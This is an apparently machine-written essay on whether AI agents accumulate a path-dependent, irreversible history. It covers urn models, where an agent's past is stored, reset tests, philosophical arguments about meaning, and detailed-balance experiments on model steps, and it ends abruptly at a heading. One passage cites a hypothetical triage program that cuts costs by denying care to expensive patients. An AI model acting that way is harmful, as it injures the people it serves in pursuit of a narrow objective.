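# Path dependence and irreversibility in AI agents: whether they can accumulate a history that shapes later behaviour

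## What path dependence and irreversibility mean, and where an AI agent keeps its past

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act and any stores of information that software gives it. The software, which engineers call the scaffold, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and manages its memory. Agents built to work across many tasks and sessions raise two questions: whether an agent's past changes what it does later, and whether anyone can undo that change. Some writers argue that present agents lack the lasting, irreversible past that shapes how people make sense of things, a claim that is hard to assess without separating the two questions.

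Social scientists have often failed to separate path dependence from irreversibility. Path dependence is their usual term for the influence of the past. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, defines it for economic historians as the dependence of outcomes on the path of previous outcomes, "rather than simply on current conditions". Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, pairs this with the idea that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse once a society has taken them. But a toy example from probability theory shows that a system's behaviour can depend entirely on its past even when the system is easy to restore to an earlier state.

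### The Pólya urn

In the 1920s, the mathematician George Pólya devised an urn scheme to model, among other things, the spread of infectious disease. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process.

The chance of drawing red starts at 1/2. After two reds the urn holds three red balls and one blue, so the chance of red is 3/4; after two blues it is 1/4. In general, after n draws of which r were red, the chance of red is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Early draws move this chance a lot (the first takes it to 2/3 or 1/3), but the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point, so the share of red balls settles down. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the classic result that the long-run share is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0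 and 1. Any particular sequence of n draws with r reds has probability r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(r!(n − r)!) such sequences. The product is 1/(n + 1), whatever r is, so every possible count of reds is equally likely, and urns that follow the same rule end up with different mixtures.

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it will do next. For the urn, that is the number of balls of each colour. A system is path dependent if different histories can leave it in different states, so that it later behaves differently.

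The past affects later behaviour only through the trace it leaves. Someone who counts the balls in the urn just before the hundredth draw can predict that draw exactly as well as someone who watched the first ninety-nine. W. Ross Ashby made the general point in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A visitor sees a dog cringe as a car goes by, and the behaviour makes no sense to him until the owner explains that a car ran the dog over six months ago. The visitor needs that history only because he cannot see inside the dog. If he could see whatever the accident left there, the dog's present condition would be enough to explain the cringing. So Puffert's contrast between the past and "current conditions" holds only when the list of current conditions is incomplete. Page (2005) makes the same point formally in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, saying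 that one can always write a history as a state.

A process can depend on its history without depending on the order of events. In the urn, red-then-blue and blue-then-red each have probability 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, and both leave two balls of each colour. *Computational Mechanics*, a paper on finding structure in random processes, defines histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that can follow, as these two do. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, reserves "path dependence" for processes in which order matters, so he calls the urn "phat dependent", shuffling the letters of "path". If jurors announce their votes in turn, a juror who only counts the earlier votes is phat dependent, while one who also cares who spoke first is path dependent in Page's sense. The broader usage is more convenient for AI agents because it includes any lasting effect of experience,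 but Page's distinction is real and experiments can test for it.

Suppose someone records the urn's contents, makes fifty more draws, then empties the urn and refills it from the record. The odds are then exactly what they were before the fifty draws. The urn is resettable, meaning that someone outside it can restore an earlier state from a saved copy, called a checkpoint in computing. Left to itself, the urn only gains balls, so it can never return to one red and one blue. This makes it irreversible, meaning that it cannot return to an earlier state by its own workings. (Physicists also ask whether a process looks statistically the same when run backwards, which is a different property.) A change is permanent only if the system cannot reverse it and nobody outside can restore the earlier state.

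The influence of the past can fade even when a process is irreversible. If the urn's rule is changed so that each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour, the urn still never returns to its opening contents. Yet Pemantle reports that its share of red always ends up at one half, whatever mix it starts with. History affects every draw but not the long-run share. Page concludes that evidence of the past affecting one outcome is weak evidence that it affects where a system ends up. He also gives conditions under which the influence of history must fade: a finite number of states, rules that never change, and some route, however unlikely, from any state to any other. To show that a path is closed, one has to show that no sequence of steps leads back to it, which is difficult.

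### Four places where an agent's past can lie

An agent resembles the urn. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) models an agent as a state with two rules. One rule computes the model's input from the state, and the other computes the next state from the old state and the model's output. The model's output corresponds to the random draw from the urn, and the scaffold corresponds to the hand that adds a ball.

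How much of its past such a system can carry depends on its memory. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with bounded memory can behave only in ways that a finite-state machine can. Page's conditions for history to fade could then apply in principle. In practice, there are so many possible states that no agent would run long enough for this to happen, and its recent path will be a better guide to its behaviour than any long-run pattern.

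An agent's past can lie in four places.

| Place | Who writes to it | How long it lasts | Whether copies of the agent share it | Who can erase it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, through training | Until the developer retrains or retires the model | Yes, all copies of that version | The developer, or anyone else who holds the weights |
| Context | Users, tools, the scaffold and the model | One session, or less if the scaffold shortens it | No, unless someone duplicates the session | Whoever runs the scaffold, often the user too |
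| Persistent memory | The agent, its developers, sometimes other agents | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | Only copies with access to the same store | Whoever administers the store, and agents with write access |
| The outside world | The agent through its tools, and everyone else | As long as the record or consequence lasts | Any copy that can reach it | Whoever controls that part of the world; sometimes nobody |

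The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns input into output. All copies of a model share the same weights, and so the same training history. What one copy does changes the weights only if the developer later trains on a record of it. Many agents built to learn over time leave the weights unchanged, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *PATH-Bench* (2026), because constant retraining is expensive and risks destroying abilities the model already has. Customers can lose access to this part of the past when a model is retired, because requests to it then fail whether or not the developer has kept a copy.

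The context is the text a model receives when it produces output, including the record of the current session. It is detailed, but its space is limited. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) puts the usual limit at 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), with perhaps a million for the largest models, and estimates that an academic paper takes up about 10,000. When space runs low, many scaffolds replace the conversation with a summary written by another model, which programmers call compaction. An agent can therefore lose much of its past mid-session.

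Persistent memory is information that the scaffold stores outside the weights and puts back into the context in later sessions. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes memory within a task from memory across tasks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells businesses an agent service that can use both. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and the agent's state is lost when the session ends. A developer can attach a memory store, a folder of text documents that the agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. Several agents can share one store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests that an organisation might let all its agents read a common store and give each user a private one that the agent can both read and edit. Developers can look up which session produced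 a memory and roll the store back to an earlier version. They can do this only until the store is deleted, because according to Anthropic's *Memory Stores*, nobody can then retrieve its memories or their past versions.

A stored memory also has to reach the model before it can affect the agent's behaviour. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the whole repository from the part that the scaffold retrieves for a given step. Some systems store raw records of past tasks, others store critiques of them, and others condense many records into a few general rules. The more a system condenses, the larger the number of different histories that will leave the same trace.

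An agent's past can also persist in the outside world. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) adopts a definition in which an agent acts by invoking other systems and changing their state, so its errors can spread into records and later decisions. A file that an agent wrote can also affect its later behaviour if it opens the file again. Resetting works only partially here. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves a checkpoint at each user prompt, but Anthropic says the rewind command does not undo file changes that the agent made through shell commands, most edits by subordinate agents, or most changes that people make outside the program. By default, the program deletes the saved file versions after about 30 days.

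Users of Claude Code can also rewind only the conversation or only the files. The agent then either finds edits that its context doesn't record or has a context that describes edits that no longer exist. These partial resets can lead to hysteresis, where behaviour does not return to its starting point after the cause of a change is gone.

### What a model with fixed weights can draw on

A model with fixed weights has nowhere to keep a trace of earlier conversations outside the four places. The *Capability Framework* writes an agent's action as a = π(o, m; θ), where o is what the agent observes, m is its memory and θ is the underlying model. A second equation updates the memory from the old memory, the observation and the action. Neither equation has a separate term for the past. If the weights and the input are the same, the probabilities of every possible output are the same too. Two such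 runs may still differ, but only because the scaffold usually picks among likely outputs at random.

Anthropic's programming interface, for example, keeps no record of a conversation between requests by default, so a program must send the full history every time, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. The developer may invent the model's earlier replies. A model that receives an invented conversation is in the same position as one that receives a real one with the same wording. Anthropic is testing an option that stores the conversation on its servers for up to an hour after its last use, but this changes only who holds the text.

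While testing compaction, Waites set the threshold to zero, so that a single message triggered it, and then asked the agent whether it had undergone compaction. The agent answered no. It described the summary in its context accurately, but explained it as a briefing from the system. When Waites added a line to the context giving the number of compactions so far, the same model with the same prompts answered correctly. Compaction had left a trace in the first case too, but the trace didn't indicate where it came from, and the model had no other evidence.

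### The wipe test

A basic test for path dependence is to make an identical copy of an agent that has some history, wipe the copy's stores, and compare how the two perform the same task. Because the outputs are partly random, the comparison needs many runs of each. If the two still behave differently, the cause is the contents of the stores, and so the agent's past.

Ashby tests whether one part of a system affects another by changing the first, holding the rest fixed and watching the next step. Wiping an agent's stores one at a time uses the same logic to find where an effect resides. Ashby cautions that the result holds only for the states compared. A stored note about a user's nut allergy, for example, may make no difference to a programming task but a large difference to a dinner order, so a single null result is weak evidence that a store has no effect. The test can also miss a delayed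 effect unless it runs for several steps.

PATH-Bench comes close to this design. Yang and colleagues gave eight kinds of memory software to the same language model with its weights frozen. They scored each agent on a probe task before it had any relevant experience, then again at intervals while it worked through 100 other tasks. The probes added nothing to memory. On programming problems, with histories made up mostly of helpful tasks, an agent called AutoSkill, which saves reusable procedures, scored 6.67 percentage points higher on later probes than at the start. AWM, which extracts workflows from past tasks, scored 4.67 points lower. Yang and colleagues also compare the agents with the bare model, but that comparison removes the memory software along with its contents, so the agent's own starting score is the better control.

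Testing whether order matters requires comparing agents that have had the same experiences in different orders. In a preliminary study, Yang and colleagues did this with a fixed set of tasks, and the agents' ranking changed with the order. This result is only suggestive, because rankings can flip by chance when scores are close. A Pólya urn could not produce an order effect, since its later draws depend on how many balls of each colour have been drawn, not on the order in which they were drawn.

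The wipe test has its own bias as a measure of reversibility, because an experimenter can wipe only what they can access. Context and memory files are easy to wipe, and weights can be restored if someone saved an earlier checkpoint. But the experimenter can't erase an email that a customer has already read, or the customer's opinion of it. An agent that looks fully resettable in a laboratory may therefore have left many effects in the world that nobody can reverse.

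## The argument that meaning needs a past that cannot be undone

Nobody can make a customer unread an email, but whoever runs the agent that sent it can put the agent back as it was before it wrote a word. The customer is stuck with the exchange and the agent is not. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this difference goes deep, because on their view people can make sense of things only from inside a past they are stuck with. Reconstructed, the argument runs:

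1. Human meaning depends on a past that forms the person and that nobody can take back.
2. An agent's past does not form it in this way.
3. Someone can reset or copy whatever past the agent keeps.
4. So the agent lacks what human meaning-making rests on.

The first premise comes mainly from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, with some support from the English moral philosopher Bernard Williams. *The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) comes closest to asserting all three premises and the conclusion. Other writers hold one or two of the premises, sometimes for reasons unrelated to meaning.

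"Meaning" here covers both making sense of a situation and having something matter. Heidegger thought the two were inseparable, since a person can't understand what a hammer is without having some use for hammers. Williams wrote only about the second sense, specifically what makes a life worth continuing.

Premise 1 sets two requirements, and the conclusion follows if an agent fails either one. A defender therefore needs only one of premises 2 and 3, so a critic who accepts premise 1 has to answer both. The conclusion leaves open whether an agent could make sense of things in some non-human way, and ruling that out would take a further premise.

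### Heidegger and Williams on the first premise

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger distinguishes the past of things from the past of people, which he calls having-been. He gives the example of old household equipment in a museum, which still exists, perhaps undamaged, although the world in which people used it is gone. A person's past isn't behind her in that way. She grew up with a language, a family and a period that she did not choose, and she does everything afterwards as someone they have shaped. Heidegger calls this thrownness, and it means that she can reject her upbringing but can't start from nothing.

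That part of Heidegger's account supports "nobody can take back". But he also held that what someone's past amounts to depends on the future she is heading for. A failed apprenticeship, for example, may turn out to be the start of a career. On his account, then, a person cannot escape her past, but what it amounts to can still change. Premise 1 is wrong if it treats a formative past as a fixed record.

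Heidegger's other contribution is being-towards-death, the way people live with death as a possibility that is certain, has no known date, and cannot be taken over by anyone else. Shakeri gives a common short version, in which limited time makes choices urgent and urgency gives rise to care, Heidegger's term for people's concerned involvement in what they do. *Being and Time* reverses this order. Care is the basic structure, and only a being that already has it can die in Heidegger's sense. On this account, an entity without being-towards-death would still lack care, but giving a machine a limited lifespan would not produce it, which matters for a proposal discussed below.

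Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its heroine from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. She is bored and cold, and she refuses another dose and dies. Williams argues that she faces a dilemma. If her character stays the same, everything that could happen to a person of that character will eventually have happened to her. If it changes without limit, she has no reason now to want that future, because the person living it will not share the desires that give her a reason to live. The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures don't wear out with repetition, especially if they are spaced apart.

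Even if Williams is right, the essay supports premise 1 less than one might expect. Elina's past is as irreversible as anyone's, and her trouble is that she has too much of it. Wiping her memory once a century would cure the boredom. Williams could object that the woman who woke up afterwards would not have the future Elina had hoped for, but that objection is about continuity of character and does not show that meaning needs a past that cannot be erased.

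Williams's essay *Moral Luck* (1976) is a better source. It describes a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver feels something that no bystander feels, and Williams thinks people would have doubts about a driver who got over it too readily. The driver can apologise or offer compensation, but he will always be the person who did it. The event both forms him and can't be taken back, as premise 1 requires.

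### How writers apply the argument to AI

Shakeri, a data scientist, uses Heidegger's vocabulary to interpret machine learning and does not claim that any part of a model literally is what Heidegger described. He objects to a proposal by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to strip a model down to a "cognitive core" that reasons well and looks up everything else. In his best-known line, Shakeri writes that "The Cognitive Core has a library; it does not have a history." He argues that people are their past and do not query it through a programming interface.

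This is premise 2, but it fits Karpathy's proposed system better than the models in use. Current models don't look up most of the information they use. Training has changed their weights, which shape their behaviour directly, so training is more like an upbringing than a library. Öhman (2025), in *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, interprets AI as the agency of a synthesised past, and that past is mostly other people's. Their writing formed the model before any particular agent did anything. A defender of premise 2 can therefore grant that models have a formative past but deny that it is the agent's own.

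For premise 3, Shakeri turns to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. When the system fails, the episode ends and another starts, so it has what he calls "infinite lives". He adds that the usual formula discounts future rewards only to keep an infinite sum finite, not to represent mortality. He is right about the usual motive, but the same formula can also represent mortality. With a reward of 1 at every step and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the total is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 1/(1 − 0.99), which is 100. If rewards instead count in full but each step carries a 1% chance of ending the system permanently, the chance of surviving t steps is 0.99ᵗ, and the expected total is again 100.

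In ordinary episodic training, the objective also counts rewards only until the episode ends, so a policy that walks off a cliff gets no credit for later attempts. The training process continues across episodes, and restarting the environment does not undo the weight changes caused by the fall. A system that has fallen a thousand times in simulation may therefore be very good at avoiding cliffs. Its failures were reversible in the simulated world but still changed the learner, so evidence for premise 3 can count against premise 2.

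*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) also starts from Heidegger, but treats the mortality that AI agents lack as something engineers could supply. It defines an agent as sensitive to a state of the world if that state changes the agent's sensors, its means of acting or its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions). A terminal state is one that the agent can't leave whatever it does. In most simulations, such a state triggers a restart. An agent counts as mortal only if it has to contend with terminal states from which it sees no continuation and which no outside reset will undo.

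Christov-Moore and colleagues formally measure what an agent loses in a terminal state as empowerment, which is how much its choice of action can influence what happens next. An agent with four actions that reliably lead to four different states has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of empowerment over its next step. In a terminal state, all four actions lead to the same state, which gives log₂ 1, or zero. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high will therefore avoid terminal states, as well as paths that close off many options without killing it. The researchers expect such agents to become cautious about irreversible actions and, because other agents can widen or narrow their options, to take an interest in others' welfare.

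The evidence that mortality makes agents cautious is better than the evidence that it makes them care about others. In one line of work that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite, simulated agents that try to maximise the variety of their possible futures go straight to food when their energy runs low and explore when it doesn't, although they are not rewarded for surviving. In another, agents had to keep their internal condition in balance to stay alive. Being able to observe a partner's condition did not lead an agent to help, and agents helped only when their own drive included the partner's deficit. Christov-Moore and colleagues take this to support their view that care comes from extending the boundaries of the self. It also fits the order in *Being and Time*, since the agents' concern for each other came from an addition to their drive and not from being mortal.

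Consumer products are a more familiar setting for premise 2. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) quotes OpenAI telling users about its memory features that "the more you use it, the more useful it becomes", and Google assuring people that Gemini "understands you". *On Memory* objects that the model reads its saved fragments as if for the first time. It concedes that a friend's memory also forgets and rebuilds, but argues that the friend rebuilds it as the same vulnerable person, whose obligations continued in the meantime, whereas in the machine's case "the continuity is staged".

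Maconochie's *Memory as Ledger, Not Scar* illustrates the same contrast with a ledger, which lists what happened, and a scar, which is a change in the thing it happened to. The image suggests what to look for in an agent's behaviour. One would expect a ledger entry to affect behaviour when someone consults it, on the matters it records, while a scar can affect behaviour anywhere.

In *Noosemia*, De Santis and Rizzi (2025) lean towards the opposite view. They mainly discuss users' tendency to attribute a mind to generative AI because it is fluent and opaque, and they say explicitly that this tendency is not evidence of a mind. But they also say that if people want to remain the last link in the chain of interpretation, they must recognise that agents "continue to acquire interpretative stakes" in it. An agent that breaks a goal into parts, acts, reads the result and revises its plan is already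 deciding what counts as relevant. De Santis and Rizzi hold that the limits on this are technical and do not come from what kind of thing an agent is.

"Stakes" can mean a share in something or something to lose, and their examples support only the first. An agent that reads a hundred documents and reports on three of them does a large share of the interpreting, but it may have nothing to lose if it picks the wrong three. Two later works also give machines a share of interpretation without treating them as human-like interpreters. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) describes a loop in which a person frames a question and the model supplies an "artificial interpretation", a pattern-based mapping from prompt to text. The risk is that a user who gets an unhedged answer won't realise there was anything left to interpret. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that people, models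 and institutions increasingly stabilise the meanings of words together, because people take up what models generate. A growing machine share of interpretation is compatible with the argument's conclusion, but it makes that conclusion less comforting, because systems that lack what human meaning-making rests on could still settle much of what people take things to mean.

A related objection to premise 1 draws on *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), which holds that meaning comes from long-running practices of writing and interpretation, not from an isolated mind or an isolated text. If so, the history that gives words their sense is public, and a model trained on the written record has some access to it without a life of its own. The objection is serious if "meaning" is the sense of a sentence. It doesn't apply to the lorry driver, who shares a language with the bystanders but differs from them in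 having driven the lorry.

### Two senses of taking back a past

The argument is weakened by its use of "take back", which has more than one sense. Taking back an event could mean making it the case that the event never happened. Nobody can do this for a person or an agent. If an operator restores Monday's checkpoint on Friday, the agent still did what it did on Wednesday, and only the traces are gone. In this sense, premise 1 holds but premise 3 is false.

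Taking back an event could instead mean removing its effects. Operators can often do this to an agent, so premise 3 is roughly true. But the effects of events on people also fade. People forget, wounds heal, and convictions formed at twenty may leave no trace by sixty. For premise 1 to hold on this reading, meaning would have to depend on effects that never fade, which is hard to believe.

The argument works only if "take back" means the same thing throughout, and the best candidate is restoring a whole earlier state. Nobody can return a person to exactly how she was last Tuesday. People lose particular effects of their past, but always by moving to a later state with its own history. Fully restoring an agent's internal state is routine if someone has saved its weights, context and files. This is a real difference between people and such agents, though it leaves out the agent's effects on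 the outside world.

If someone copies an agent on Tuesday, both copies keep Monday's history and can then go different ways. Copying therefore challenges the idea that a past belongs to exactly one individual. The lorry driver's regret seems to depend on that idea, because if there were fifty of him, all with the same memory of the accident, it would be unclear which of them should feel responsible. Making the past impossible to erase would not solve this puzzle about identity and responsibility.

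### A backup that nobody uses

Suppose two agents have the same history, but one of them has a saved copy that nobody will ever open. It would be odd if the copy alone made one agent's past formative and the other's not. Likewise, if a laboratory discovered that it had accidentally stored a complete record of a woman's brain last week, her week would not have been less meaningful. Harry Frankfurt made a similar argument about responsibility in 1969. He imagined a device that would have forced a man to make a certain choice, but was never used because the man made that choice anyway. Frankfurt argued that the unused device does not excuse the man.

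A defender can reply that knowing about the backup changes how people treat their decisions. Someone playing a video game with a saved position takes risks she would otherwise avoid, and if people came to rely on backups they might stop treating any decision as final. This seems right, but the change comes from believing there is a backup. A player who wrongly thinks she has a saved position will be just as reckless, and one who has forgotten about hers will be careful. Applied to agents, the reply becomes a prediction that an agent's behaviour depends on what its context contains about resets, whether or not a backup exists.

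Christov-Moore and colleagues give support to both sides of the question of whether an unused backup matters. They measure how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it, so breaking a jar is less reversible than taking off its lid. By that measure a backup matters even if it is never used, because it makes a change easier to undo. But they also say that terminality is relative to the agent. A state is still terminal from the agent's position if outsiders could repair the agent but it can do nothing to bring that about. Their definition of mortality depends on whether a reset does rescue the agent, not on whether one could. An agent with an unused backup is therefore mortal by that definition, even though its breakdown could be reversed with little time and energy.

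The simulated agents that head for food when their energy is low are a practical example of the same point. Their researchers can restart the program whenever they like, but this doesn't change the agents' behaviour, which is shaped by the structure of the task as the agents meet it. Within that task, an absorbing state leaves an agent no further options.

Actually resetting an agent may not help the argument either. Restoring Monday's checkpoint on Friday brings back the Monday agent and discards how it changed over the four days since. If those days had any value to the agent, it loses them in the reset. Resettability also exposes an agent to a kind of loss that people don't face, although Premise 3 presents it as protection from loss.

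### People with severe amnesia

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old American with severe epilepsy. Molaison lived for another 55 years and could form almost no new conscious memories. He still held conversations, made jokes and worried about whether he had upset anyone, which suggests his life had more meaning than we would expect if meaning depended on carrying one's past forward in memory. *I'm having an argument with myself* (Carrigan, 2013), which relays an essay by Mike Jay in the *London Review of Books*, picks out Molaison's report of "arguing with himself" and suggests that a lack of memory may make people more reflective. One man's remark, reported third-hand, is too little evidence for that theory, but it does at least show someone trying to make sense of his situation without a usable record of how he had got there.

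The natural reply is that Molaison still had much of his past. He kept most of his memories of childhood and youth, along with his language and manners. Experience also continued to change him, even when he could not recall it. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, he got much better at it over three days, with no recollection of having tried it before.

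This reply saves premise 1 by requiring only that the past has changed the person, whether or not she can recall it. But that makes premise 2 harder to defend, because training similarly leaves a model with abilities and dispositions but no memory of the occasions that produced them. Anyone who counts Molaison's mirror drawing as formation needs a further reason to deny that training counts too.

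One such reason is that Molaison's practice was his own, whereas a developer trained the agent's weights before the agent existed. An agent whose weights are fixed after release is in some ways worse off than Molaison, since it can keep notes but can't become more skilled through practice. *On Memory* suggests another reason, that "a continuous someone was there across the gap". That is plausible of Molaison, who was one living body throughout, but it changes the argument. The agent's problem becomes the lack of a continuous subject, which no improvement in its memory, however permanent, would provide.

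Amnesia also makes it doubtful that the lack is all or nothing. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a set of capacities, from representing the environment to learning from surprises, that systems have to different degrees. They place episodic memory, the recall of particular events, among the additional capacities of more sophisticated agents. Molaison had lost much of this capacity but kept most of the others. If meaning-making is similar, the conclusion should be about how much an agent lacks and in which respects.

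### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, challenges the ledger image most directly. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler made a broader claim about all writing, and Metacosmics, a memory studies project that uses his work, treats even maps and graphs as memory put outside the body. If notes can be part of a mind, an agent's memory files might be part of its past, and the objection that it only keeps a ledger would no longer hold.

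Clark and Chalmers count a written record as part of a person's mind only under certain conditions. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what it says without checking. They add, with some hesitation, that each entry is there because he endorsed it at some earlier time. An agent's memory files often meet the first three conditions, since the scaffold can load them at every session and a model will usually take them at face value. They are less certain to meet the fourth, because a developer or another agent may have written the entry. De Santis and Rizzi similarly predict that agents will fit theories of extended cognition better as they gain tools and memory.

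Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, give the strongest grounds for resisting this. They argue that a language model keeps no state between calls, and that adding earlier text to its input does not change this. Any apparent persistence depends on how someone selects, summarises or reorders that text. Omitting a line may lead the agent to abandon a commitment. They question whether there is one identifiable agent and make no claim about meaning, but their point supports premise 2, because a past that someone else assembles afresh each time looks more like a briefing than like having-been.

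As an argument about agents, this proves less than Perrier and Bennett want, because the model is stateless but the agent's scaffold and stores are not. Somebody could tamper with those stores, but somebody could also tamper with Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers accept this and suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. However, the notebook is a smaller part of Otto than the files are of an agent. Without his notebook, Otto still has a body, habits and a past, whereas an agent with fixed weights that lost its files would have nothing to distinguish it from other copies of the model.

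Shakeri's distinction between querying a past and being one suggests another reply. The address in Otto's notebook is information, but the lorry driver's accident is more than information to him. Copying every fact about the accident into the notebook would not make Otto the driver. Clark and Chalmers's case concerns beliefs and doesn't show that a notebook could carry guilt or a change of character. The reply is weaker against agents whose files contain rules of conduct and working procedures, because those govern what the agent does as well as what it can report.

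The example of Otto's notebook makes it plausible that stored files can belong to an agent's formative past. If they can, premise 2 is false. But someone could still delete the files, so premise 3 would stand, and the defender needs only one of the two premises. The critic therefore also needs the example of the unused backup, which makes it doubtful that the mere possibility of erasing files matters.

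### What experiments can and cannot settle

Parts of this dispute are about behaviour. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) presents a theory of how shared history changes what words mean to people, and names results that would refute it. One is that "a model told about an encounter behaves exactly like one changed by it", which can be tested by comparing the two models.

Premise 2 needs some care with agents whose weights are fixed. Suppose one agent spends forty turns negotiating with a hostile supplier and keeps the transcript, while another gets a paragraph describing the negotiation. They may well behave differently afterwards, but that could be because the paragraph leaves things out. A fair comparison would give the second agent the whole transcript, presented in the same way. The two agents would then have identical weights and input, so having gone through the negotiation would have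 the same effect as being told everything about it. A difference could remain only if the negotiation had changed something that the transcript does not reproduce, such as the weights. As a claim about behaviour, Premise 2 is therefore true of some designs and may be false of others.

Whether the past matters to the agent, as the accident matters to the driver, is a different question from whether it changes the agent's behaviour. Shakeri's account shows how easily the two can be confused. He says it describes what sort of entity an AI system is and does not compete with causal explanations of the system's failures, so no behavioural result could test it. But he also says that these systems "can only ever optimize the objectives they are given" and can't recognise when optimising is the wrong thing to do. His example is a medical triage program that is told to cut costs and does so by denying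 care to expensive patients. One could test this claim by giving a language model agent the same objective and seeing whether it objects. If it did, Shakeri could reply that training had rewarded such objections, so objecting was just more optimisation. That may be correct, but it replaces a prediction about what agents will do with an interpretation of what they do.

Experiments are still relevant to the second kind of claim, because some of the reasons people give for it are factual. For example, someone might argue that nothing can matter to an agent because its experiences leave no mark on it. Researchers can test whether experiences leave a mark. If they do, that person needs another reason, and might argue instead that the agent lacks a living body or a continuous subject. Measuring memory or reversibility can't settle whether meaning requires either of those.

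## Testing whether language model steps run equally well in reverse

The shortest history an agent can have is a single step, in which a model turns an input into an output. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, tested whether such steps are reversible in the physicist's sense. A process is statistically reversible if, once it has settled down, a recording of it looks the same played backwards. They found that the steps of several agents come close to this. The experiments tested agents that carry almost nothing from one step to the next, so the finding doesn't show that agents in general lack an irreversible past.

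### Detailed balance and the loop test

Suppose a system hops between states, and each hop depends only on the state it is in. Let P(g|f) be the probability that a system in state f goes next to state g, and let π(f) be the share of its time that it spends in f in the long run. The system satisfies detailed balance if, for every pair of states,

π(f)P(g|f) = π(g)P(f|g).

The left side is how often the system moves from f to g, and the right side is how often it moves back. For three states A, B and C, multiplying the equations for A to B, B to C and C to A puts each π once on each side, so they all cancel. The product of the three transition probabilities clockwise round the loop therefore equals the product anticlockwise. The same holds for loops of any length, and a researcher can check it without knowing how much time the system spends in each state.

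Here is one loop that passes and one that fails. Any probability left over is the chance of staying put.

| Step | Loop that passes | Loop that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B to C | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C to A | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Clockwise product** | **0.016** | **0.216** |
| A to C | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C to B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B to A | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Anticlockwise product** | **0.016** | **0.008** |

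The system in the failing loop is 27 times as likely to complete a clockwise circuit as an anticlockwise one, so anyone watching a long recording could tell whether it was playing forwards or backwards. A tally of the time spent in each state would not reveal the direction, because the system spends a third of its time in each.

The steps in the passing loop have a preferred direction too. A system in C is four times as likely to move to A as a system in A is to move to C. But the system spends 4/7 of its time in A and only 1/7 in C, so moves from A to C (4/7 × 0.1) are as frequent as moves from C to A (1/7 × 0.4). A system that starts in C will tend to drift towards A until the shares of time in each state settle.

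When detailed balance holds, each state has a potential V, a kind of height, such that

ln[P(g|f)/P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g).

(Song and colleagues include a scale factor, which can be set to 1.) In the passing loop, A has height 0, B has height ln 2 (about 0.7), and C has height ln 4 (about 1.4). A downhill step is more likely than its reverse. The failing loop can't have a potential, because every clockwise step would have to descend by ln 3. After three steps, the system would be back at A but about 3.3 lower than it started.

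### Words whose letters add up to 100

In the first experiment, Song and colleagues gave a model a word whose letters sum to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. Given WIZARDS, it might answer BUZZY. Three models each did this about 20,000 times. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5.

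Claude favoured the word ATTITUDE. Given PERSONAL, it answered ATTITUDE all 3,500 times. Given ATTITUDE, it answered PERSONAL only 31 times in 3,542 and usually failed to give a valid new word. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these two rates puts the potential of PERSONAL 4.7 above that of ATTITUDE. This measures the potential but doesn't test whether one exists, because the words that Claude connected in both directions form a star centred on ATTITUDE, and a star always has a potential because it has no loops.

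GPT-5 Nano's wider range made a real test possible. Song and colleagues found 140 sets of three words in which the model had moved in both directions between every pair. For each set, they added up the logarithms of the transition probabilities going around the three words in one direction, then did the same for the other direction. The two sums agreed to within sampling error, as detailed balance predicts.

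### An agent that proposes formulas

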